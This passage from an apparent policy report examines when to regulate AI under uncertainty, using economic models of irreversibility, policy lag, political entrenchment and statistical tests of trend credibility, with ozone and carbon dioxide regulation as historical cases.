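Regulating and waiting may both be irreversible, whereas with a forest it is obvious which choice is. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* distinguishes the sunk cost of environmental damage, which favours an earlier and stricter policy, from the sunk cost of the policy itself, which favours a later and weaker one. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk policy costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible damage.

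This result comes from work on environmental policy, and it probably does not apply to every AI rule. Repealing a reporting duty gives a government most of its flexibility back, but repealing a ban restores much less if the ban has closed firms and scattered their staff. Some uses of AI may also be hard to withdraw. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after teachers had established that the models harmed learning.

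### When better science is on the way

People often defend delay by saying that scientists will soon know more. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examine this argument with a model of a product that may be toxic. A society consumes the product in two periods. Part of what it consumes in the first stays in the environment, and the eventual damage depends on the accumulated total. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk today and ask whether the one that expects better research results before the second period should consume less now.

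Better research has two opposing effects. The society can later match its consumption to the true danger, which makes it better off on average and gives it less reason to hold back now, an effect Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". But its later exposure to the risk will also vary more with what researchers find, and a cautious society prepares for that uncertainty by cutting back early, or "act then learn".

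Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists describe these with a utility function *v*(*x*), the value people get from consuming an amount *x*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v″*/*v′*, measures how much they dislike risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v‴*/*v″*, measures how much uncertainty about the future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better science favours earlier prevention only if *P* exceeds 2*A*. In a common family of utility functions, *A* = *γ*/*x* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*x*, where *γ* is relative risk aversion, so the condition becomes *γ* < 1.

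That is a demanding condition, and nobody knows whether it holds. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100. In their numerical example with *γ* = 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when the society could not remove the pollutant faster than it decayed naturally. With *γ* = 2 and no such limit, better information increased first-period consumption.

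Economists still disagree about how far irreversibility supports caution. Gollier and Treich conclude that, overall, there is a weak economic basis for keeping more options open when uncertainty is greater, because other effects can outweigh irreversibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, though not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. A regulator therefore cannot treat the expectation that the science will improve as a general argument for either waiting or acting early.

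### Adopting a risky technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, the damage in each sector that uses the technology is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

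Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely. In one numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for damage adopt the technology first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

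Their most surprising result is that when potential damages are larger than the technology's output, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement increases the damage a disaster would do. It also puts more of the technology's benefits in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. When damages are small compared with output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. A steep trend in capability is therefore an argument for restraint only if the potential harm is large and grows with the capability.

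Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows them down but cannot change which sectors adopt first, and the most dangerous uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the technology from the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk has fallen far enough, while allowing it elsewhere. A regulator would need to know roughly where the damage would occur.

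The model generously assumes that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, a long delay teaches them less, and some early adoption becomes worthwhile as an experiment. The model also assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, is no more likely in a later year than in an earlier one. If more capable systems are more likely to cause one, early years without a disaster are less reassuring than the model implies. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that determine the best path, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than recommendations.

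### Whether a rule can arrive in time

All these calculations assume that a rule takes effect as soon as a government wants it. In practice there is a policy lag, the time between deciding that a rule is needed and the rule taking effect.

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles at a steady rate and the worrying level is three doublings away, or eight times the current level. If each doubling takes 7 months, the government has 21 months before the worrying level is reached. If each takes 131 days, it has about 13 months. Both rates are published estimates for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. With a policy lag of 18 months, the rule takes effect three months early in the slower case and about five months late in the faster one.

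Working backwards gives the latest safe moment to decide. At the slower rate, 18 months is about 2.6 doublings, so the government must decide when systems are still at roughly a sixth of the worrying level. At the faster rate, it is about 4.2 doublings, so the government must decide at about an eighteenth of that level. Many people would struggle to see such systems as a threat, but a legislature that waited until they looked nearly dangerous would be too late at either rate.

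The lag also limits the value of waiting. In the slower case, the government can wait three months for better evidence and still have the rule in force on time, but in the faster case it has no time to wait. A rule based on later evidence can still be useful, but it will prevent less of the loss.

A regulator who knows the growth rate precisely can still mistime a rule by misjudging the worrying level. If that level is half as high as officials thought, they lose one doubling. In the slower case, this leaves 14 months instead of 21, so the 18-month rule comes too late.

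### Entrenched industries and entrenched rules

Delay can also make a rule harder to pass politically. The legal scholar Matthew Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), argues that when a risk is new, a wide range of rules is briefly politically possible, because start-ups may have no lobbyists and the industry may have no trade association. But American agencies must answer public comments, compare costs with benefits and defend their rules in court, all of which is hard when little is known about the risk. They tend to postpone the rule, and by the time they can justify it, the industry may be entrenched enough to block it.

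Wansley thinks public habits can have the same effect without any lobbying. He imagines that mobile phones had turned out to cause cancer. In 1990, when the United States had about 5 million wireless subscribers, a restriction would probably have been politically possible. Once nearly everybody owned a phone, the public would have resisted it. He is more hesitant about acting early to avoid this kind of resistance, because a later majority may have a better claim to decide for itself.

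One vivid early accident might also turn the public against a technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, such as self-driving cars, and lead to rules that are too strict.

Wansley proposes letting agencies impose temporary moratoria while they run experiments on the technology. When the experiments end, the agency would have to either begin making a rule or lift the moratorium. He concedes that randomised experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks, which include much of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

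The opposing argument is that early rules also become entrenched. Wansley himself notes that scholars have long recognised that statutes can be hard to amend or repeal. If compliance costs favour large incumbents, as Sarma and colleagues fear, those firms have a reason to defend the rule even after its original purpose has gone. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) adds that companies may circumvent a rule, or that the rule may provoke a backlash. It recommends that rules for emerging technologies be periodically reviewed and updated by default.

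Both arguments can be included in the calculation. Suppose a late rule would prevent 40% of the loss, so that the government should act now only if the probability of harm exceeds 17%. If there is also an even chance that industry will block the late rule, the threshold falls to about 6%. Now suppose the original $2 billion was the cost of a rule lasting five years. If nobody can repeal the rule and it lasts 20 years, its cost rises to $8 billion. If it prevents no more harm in the extra years, the basic threshold rises from 4% to 16%.

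The evidence does not show which kind of entrenchment is generally stronger. Wansley says he cannot prove his claims in the abstract, and he relies on cases such as fracking and e-cigarettes. An early rule with an expiry date looks like a sensible compromise, because it can be passed while regulation is still politically possible and it limits the harm from a mistake. But it also gives the industry another chance to defeat the rule at renewal, when the industry may be much stronger.

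### Disagreement over *p* and *L*

The arithmetic depends on the probability of harm and the size of the loss, and neither has an agreed value. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Expert opinion is also unstable. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

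Even in a careful model, the probability of disaster may have to come from opinion. Acemoglu and Lensman arrived at 20% by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubling it to allow for lesser harms. This is reasonable for an illustration but would be a weak basis for a law.

If the loss *L* is $10,000 billion instead of $100 billion, the threshold for the original rule falls from 4% to 0.04%, and hardly anybody could show that the probability of a new kind of harm is lower than that. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They prefer measures that would be useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems.

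However, people do not always have to agree on the probability. With a 4% threshold, an official who puts it at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both support the rule if they accept the same costs. Their dispute matters when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, such as 2% and 10%. A measured trend might help settle that dispute or show how much time is left, but only if the trend is credible.

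## What makes a measured trend credible

Two officials who put the probability of a harm at 2% and 10% may be looking at the same graph. Whether the graph should change either estimate depends on how well the trend in it passes five tests:

1. The measure means the same thing throughout the record.
2. The record is long relative to its noise.
3. A known mechanism drives the change.
4. Independent measures agree.
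5. The trend has predicted data that nobody used to fit it.

Few trends easily pass all five. A trend that fails one may still be worth acting on, and a regulator who knows which one it fails can guess how the trend is likely to mislead.

### A measure that stays the same

Changing an instrument partway through a record can create a trend or hide one. Between 1978 and 1990, a station in Albuquerque, New Mexico, measured the ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground. A straight line fitted to its readings falls by 0.85% a year. That is four times the standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the readings seem to drop abruptly by about 9% in September 1986. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) allowed for this drop in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, and the estimate became a rise of 0.10% a year with a standard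 error of 0.32%, which is no evidence of a trend. A break like this can come from a faulty instrument, a change near the station or a real change in the environment, and the readings alone do not show which.

Ignoring a jump in a record can produce a false change larger than the jump itself. With independent noise, an analyst who ignores a jump halfway through a record will find a false trend of 1.5 times the jump, divided by the length of the record. If a new instrument reads 4% higher than the old one and replaces it in the middle of a 15-year record, the false trend is 0.4% a year, or 6% over the whole period. Analysts can avoid this by estimating the jump along with the trend, but they then need roughly 50% more years of data to detect the trend. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while is better.

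A unit of a technology seldom stays the same for long. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of cost trends, Farmer and Lafond (2015) contrast electricity with television sets. A kilowatt-hour is much the same product as it was decades ago, although power stations now spend money on being cleaner and safer. Television sets have improved so much that their price alone understates the progress.

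AI benchmarks become outdated faster than most measuring instruments. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without changing ability. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, which is much like replacing an instrument. They can join the two records properly only if they run enough of the same models on both benchmarks.

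Even on a single scale, equal steps may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems could move much more easily from software tasks that take a person 3 minutes to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### A record long enough for its noise

Weatherhead and colleagues give a formula for the number of years of monthly data needed to detect a trend. That number depends on the trend's size per year, *w*; the noise, *s*, which is the standard deviation of the monthly values around the trend; and the autocorrelation, *r*, which is the correlation between one month's noise and the next's.

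An analyst who fits a straight line to the data needs to know how uncertain its slope is. If each month's noise is independent, the standard error of the slope is *s*/*n*^(3/2), where *s* is the standard deviation of the monthly noise and *n* is the number of years. A longer record contains more measurements, which divides the error by √*n*, and spreads them over a longer period, which divides it by a further *n*.

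One unusually high month tends to follow another, and a run of high months near the end of a record looks like an upward trend. A correlation of *r* between consecutive months multiplies the trend's standard error by √((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), or about 1.7 when *r* is 0.5.

By convention, analysts treat a trend as real if the estimate is more than twice its standard error. A true trend of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. For a 90% chance of passing, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors, since an estimate falls more than 1.3 standard errors below the truth only one time in ten. Setting |*w*| equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

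*n* = [3.3 × (*s*/|*w*|) × √((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))]^(2/3).

Suppose monthly readings vary by 4% around a trend of 0.4% a year, and *r* is 0.5. The expression in square brackets is 3.3 × 10 × 1.73, or about 57, so about 15 years are needed. A trend twice as steep would need about 9 years. An analyst who wrongly assumes that *r* is zero will expect to need only about 10 years for the original trend.

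A short record is weak evidence for or against a trend. After five years, the chance of detecting the 0.4% trend is only about 9%. A result of "no significant trend" at that point tells us almost nothing, because a real trend would usually give the same result. A regulator who is reassured by it risks missing a warning.

The convention also produces false alarms, since about one in 20 measures that are not changing will pass. Someone who searches through 20 such measures, all unrelated, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent trend, so it matters whether a researcher chose the measure before or after seeing the data.

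Rapid change takes much less time to detect. If a quantity changes each year by twice its monthly noise, and *r* is still 0.5, two years of data are enough. So even a short record of AI progress can be credible. However, the formula assumes monthly data, and AI developers release leading models irregularly. If the noise is independent, measuring once a year instead of once a month makes the required record about 2.3 times as long. The formula also requires an estimate of *r*. In one example, Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that detecting the trend would take 13.6 years, but estimating *r* from only two years of data would have left a range of 9 to 20 years.

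### A known mechanism

A long record can show that something has changed steadily without giving any reason to expect the change to continue. Exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, always stops eventually. It often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially before slowing and leveling off.

The table shows a quantity that starts at 1. In one column it doubles every year without limit. In the others it follows a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 10,000 or 1,000.

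| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In year 5, the S-curve with the lower ceiling is only 3% below the exponential, too close to tell apart with measurements that are uncertain by 10%. By year 15, the exponential is 34 times as high as the S-curve. The early gap is small because growth on a logistic curve slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 3% of the ceiling it has slowed by only 3%.

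More data helps if the slowdown starts early. In the United Kingdom's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the first 10 days of data fit both exponential growth and much slower growth, according to *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*. With 20 to 30 days of data, analysts could rule out exponential growth, well before the epidemic peaked on day 43.

But the slowdown may not start early. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three perfect measurements would determine a logistic curve completely, but that real processes need not follow that formula. Whatever eventually slows the growth may have no effect on the early data. For example, the first people to adopt a new technology are often enthusiasts, and their behaviour may not indicate how many other people will ever want it.

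Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can make up for some missing data. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so forecasters know a maximum even if they cannot date the turning point. In Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final number of cases settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May each year, and *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* could place the turning point before May from that seasonal decline alone.

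Without a mechanism, people often predict a plateau too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites United Nations forecasters who repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and solar power forecasters who repeatedly expected deployment to stop growing. Its main example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, in which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and concluded that growth had passed its fastest point in June 2025. They meant to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and they accepted that the data could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released did not fit the plateau.

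Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law for processes that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. A trend that is *T* years old has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two. This is a fair starting point without other information, but it treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life, and people may take an interest in a trend when it is most dramatic.

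The mechanism behind AI progress is partly known. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. But nobody fully understands why performance rises predictably with computing power, so nobody can confidently say when the improvement would stop.

### Independent measures that agree

Two measures that use different instruments and assumptions are unlikely to share a fault. For example, scientists can compare ozone readings from satellites and ground stations to find errors in either.

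Measures are often less independent than they look. If the errors of *k* equally noisy measures have a pairwise correlation of *c*, the measures provide only as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) independent ones. Four measures whose errors correlate at 0.7 provide about as much as 1.3 independent ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress in four measures:

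- an index that combines many benchmarks
- the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete
- a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks
- WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, gave strong evidence that progress had sped up. But Epoch AI points out that these three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes them natural targets for training. The three measures may all reflect the same training focus, and progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check. WeirdML is not strong evidence against an acceleration, because it covered only about a year of results from before the suspected change.

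Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence when the forecasts draw on the same information. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, just as expert surveys have. They think this consistency strengthens the evidence, though they add that all the methods have significant limitations. But the surveyed experts have probably seen the computing trends and market prices, so the three kinds of forecast are unlikely to be independent.

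### Successful predictions

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past record, so a better test is to fit the curve to the early part of the record and check how well it predicts the rest. Forecasters call this hindcasting.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to compare six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The two best known were Moore's and Wright's. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

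Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. For both, the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by roughly 2.5 percentage points with each additional year ahead. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

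They dropped one of the six laws from the comparison. It combined Moore's and Wright's laws and fitted past data well enough to seem one of the better laws, but its forecasts had large and inconsistent errors.

A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws were usually similar in size and in the same direction. Agreement between the two laws should therefore add little confidence to a forecast.

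Farmer and Lafond worked out how large a forecast error to expect. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and these shocks accumulate. In the model behind the formula for detecting a trend, by contrast, an unusually high reading does not permanently raise later readings.

A forecast *t* years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and if each has variance *K*², together they contribute *tK*². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* years of past changes, which leaves an error with variance *K*²/*m*. This error recurs every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The total variance is

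*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

With 10 years of data, the expression in brackets is 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead, 20 for ten years and 60 for twenty. When the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record is long, *t*²/*m* equals *t*, so the variance is double what it would be if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the drift is the larger part of the error. The forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same record. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for a five-year record and about 1.1 for a 20-year one.

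Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from the five most recent annual changes in cost. Squared errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size throughout, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to be followed by similar years. After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data on solar panels to estimate a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction, their figures imply about 1%.

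Farmer and Lafond's study is good evidence that cost trends persist, but it probably makes them look somewhat too reliable. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because the costs of those 13 showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out.

Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted later results, mainly those up to six months ahead. Several accelerating curves did well on each of the three measures where progress had sped up, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Most laws take much longer than six months to pass, so success over that period is only weak evidence for a forecast of what systems will be able to do when a new rule takes effect.

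### Detection, attribution and projection

Detecting a trend means showing that the change is larger than noise would explain. Attributing it means showing what caused it, and projecting it means estimating where it will go under stated assumptions. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Moore's and Wright's laws show how easy it is to detect a trend without being able to identify its cause. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while its cumulative production doubles every three years. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, fits this perfectly. So does Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production and gives a fall of 27% per doubling. In general, if cost is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is cumulative production, and *x* grows as *e*^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to *e*^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with a rate of *bg*. Nagy and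 colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied. They could therefore detect falling costs and forecast them quite well, but could not tell whether time or production was responsible.

The cause of a trend matters when a government intervenes. If a subsidy made cumulative production double every 18 months, the cost would fall by about 19% a year under Wright's law, but would still fall by 10% under Moore's law. A projection can be accurate for years and then fail when a new policy changes the conditions behind the trend.

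Epoch AI dates the acceleration in AI to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But in the same few months, developers also began using more computing power while models were answering, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The data do not show how much each change contributed, so a rule that restricted only one of them might hardly slow the trend.

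A projection can also change what happens. Early forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa were dire, and *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* concludes that they probably helped bring about the strong international response. Models that assume exponential growth can also greatly overestimate an epidemic's size, according to the paper, because they leave out interventions and changes in behaviour. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts is not wrong just because somebody acted, but nobody can then check it directly. A forecaster can reduce this problem by stating the assumptions in advance and making some predictions for dates before any response could take effect.

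## What happened when governments acted on environmental trends

Governments may not act on a measured trend even when it passes all five tests, and they have sometimes acted without one. In 1987, before scientists had established that ozone was declining worldwide, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the rise of carbon dioxide was among the best-measured trends in science for decades before any country accepted a binding limit on its emissions. Critics of precaution point to cases in which a government acted and the danger turned out not to exist.

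### A ban on spray cans

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Richard Benedick, who led the American side in the ozone negotiations, told the US Senate how scientists came to suspect CFCs of destroying ozone (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). In 1973, two researchers proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere would set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades, though they thought there was very little chlorine there. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found a source. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift slowly into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine.

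The US government acted quickly on CFCs, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. A White House task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern", and in 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. This standard is close to the European one of reasonable grounds for concern. In March 1978 three agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential spray cans. According to the Federal Register (1993), spray cans had accounted for over half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and the ban cut their CFC use by about 95%.

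The US ban on CFCs in aerosols was cheap. Some American companies had already switched to other propellants after consumer boycotts, and EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC releases from spray cans fell by about 40% between 1973 and 1977, before the ban took effect. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, add that the alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch. Most of Europe continued to use CFCs.

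### What the negotiators knew in 1987

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in September and October was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Japanese scientists had published similar readings a year earlier without recognizing their importance. Benedick says satellites had missed the loss because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below model predictions. Farman blamed CFCs. Andersen and colleagues admire him for raising the alarm but admit that blaming CFCs went beyond his evidence.

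In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals, in 1992, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer without an established trend in the harm. By Benedick's account, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might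 have had a natural cause.

Benedick leaves out some evidence that scientists were still arguing about. Researchers using satellite data had reported in 1985 that ozone was falling by about 1% a year worldwide, but ground stations showed a smaller fall. The negotiators were right not to rely on the satellite figure. A plate in the instruments had been degrading, and the researchers had assumed the wrong rate, which produced much of the trend they reported.

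Negotiators could rely on the trend in CFCs, the cause of the predicted ozone damage. These chemicals were accumulating in the atmosphere, and after a pause their worldwide production was again growing by several percent a year. According to the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, scientists advising the policymakers described what would happen to ozone if emissions kept growing at that rate, grew half as fast, or stayed where they were. The case for the treaty therefore combined a measured rise in emissions, a chemical mechanism, and a model linking them to damage that nobody had yet confirmed.

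Six months later, in March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel of more than 100 scientists confirmed the decline by publishing a reanalysis of nearly all the satellite and ground data. After allowing for the solar cycle and a regular shift in stratospheric winds, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, or only 0.1% to 0.2% a year. According to the detection formula, a change this slow would take roughly 25 to 37 years to detect with the same noise and autocorrelation as in the earlier example of a 0.4% trend, which helps explain why nobody had established it by 1987.

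The panel found strong evidence that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the losses over Antarctica, where more than half the ozone was disappearing in spring, but concluded only that trace gases such as CFCs might explain all or part of the decline elsewhere. Benedick put it more strongly to the Senate, saying the panel had implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". In the northern winter, ozone had fallen by 2.3% to 6.2%, roughly three times as much as most of the models had predicted.

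Waiting for a clear trend in ozone would have been a poor strategy over Antarctica in particular. Chlorine there had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect, and ozone began to collapse only when chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion. Someone who monitored ozone alone would have seen nothing wrong until then, when the atmosphere already contained enough long-lived CFCs to keep destroying ozone for decades.

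### How the treaty tightened

The 1987 cuts were too weak to stop ozone depletion, but the negotiators had expected to revise them. The parties had to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Independent expert panels supplied the evidence, and the parties could then use an "adjustment", which binds every party, to tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, or an amendment to add new ones.

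The reviews could also have led to weaker controls. The Montreal Protocol allowed two-thirds of the parties, if they accounted for two-thirds of consumption, to cancel the final cut to 50% based on the assessments. So the treaty gave some protection against false alarms as well as missed warnings.

In 1990 the parties agreed in London to stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward in Copenhagen. By 2016 they had made six adjustments and five amendments. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90, and Andersen and colleagues report that 99% of their production and use had ended by 2017.

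New evidence did not always drive changes in such an orderly way. In early 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to demand a faster phase-out, and President Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Within a month the chlorine compounds had dropped and the danger had passed. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) criticized the panic, with some justification. But according to the World Meteorological Organization, an international assessment in 1991 had already found ozone declining year-round everywhere outside the tropics, so the warning probably sped up a decision that the trend already supported.

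### Substitutes and costs

Historians disagree about how much the science mattered. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the ozone hole spurred governments to agree on controls, whereas Benedick says most scientists discounted it during the talks. Both could be right, since a frightening picture can make politicians act faster even when their advisers do not accept it as proof.

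The science on CFCs became less certain in the years after the first American laws, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, which rejects the usual story that scientists became certain and politicians then acted. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences report suggested a smaller threat than previously thought. Congress had first restricted non-essential uses of CFCs, which were easy to give up. In 1980 DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, patented a process for making the leading substitute. Companies had little reason to develop substitutes unless they expected regulation, and governments were reluctant to regulate until substitutes seemed likely.

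This fits the ban on spray cans very well. It fits the 1987 treaty less neatly, because a team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that year that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. But a coalition of about 500 American producers and users had already accepted international controls by September 1986. Cheap first steps and promising substitutes probably explain why governments could act on such incomplete evidence, but without Molina and Rowland's theory, nobody would have had a reason to replace a chemical that worked so well.

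### The Keeling curve

Early in the twentieth century, some scientists suspected that burning coal and oil was adding carbon dioxide to the air, but their measurements varied too much to tell. Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, built a more accurate instrument in the 1950s and found that air far from towns and forests nearly always contained about 310 parts per million. According to Monroe's *The History of the Keeling Curve*, Keeling began continuous measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in March 1958, and the first reading was 313 parts per million. The level rose until May, fell until October as northern plants grew, and repeated this pattern the next year. Once Keeling could see this cycle, he could also see that the yearly average was rising. He published both findings in 1960.

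The record, now called the Keeling curve, does well on nearly every test of credibility. A part per million means the same now as it did in 1958. The record is long, and the upward trend is much larger than the noise. The mechanism is also simple. If 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air, the calculated curve closely matches the measured one. Researchers chose the 57% to fit the two ends of the record, so the curves had to match there, but the same figure also reproduces how the curve steepens in between.

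The American agency NOAA started its own measurements on Mauna Loa in May 1974, which provided independent confirmation of Keeling's record, and has run them in parallel ever since, according to NOAA's *Monthly mean atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*. Until then the record was fragile, and budget cuts shut down Keeling's programme for a time in 1964. Roger Revelle, who recruited Keeling to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, had originally favoured large surveys about once a decade. With so few data points, people could reasonably have asked whether the rise was a random fluctuation or a change in the quality of the data, according to Scripps's *Keeling Curve Lessons*.

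The curve attracted serious attention by the early 1970s and helped launch climate research. But governments did not agree to binding limits until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which covered only industrialised countries and whose first limits applied from 2008. By 2005 the concentration of carbon dioxide had reached about 378 parts per million.

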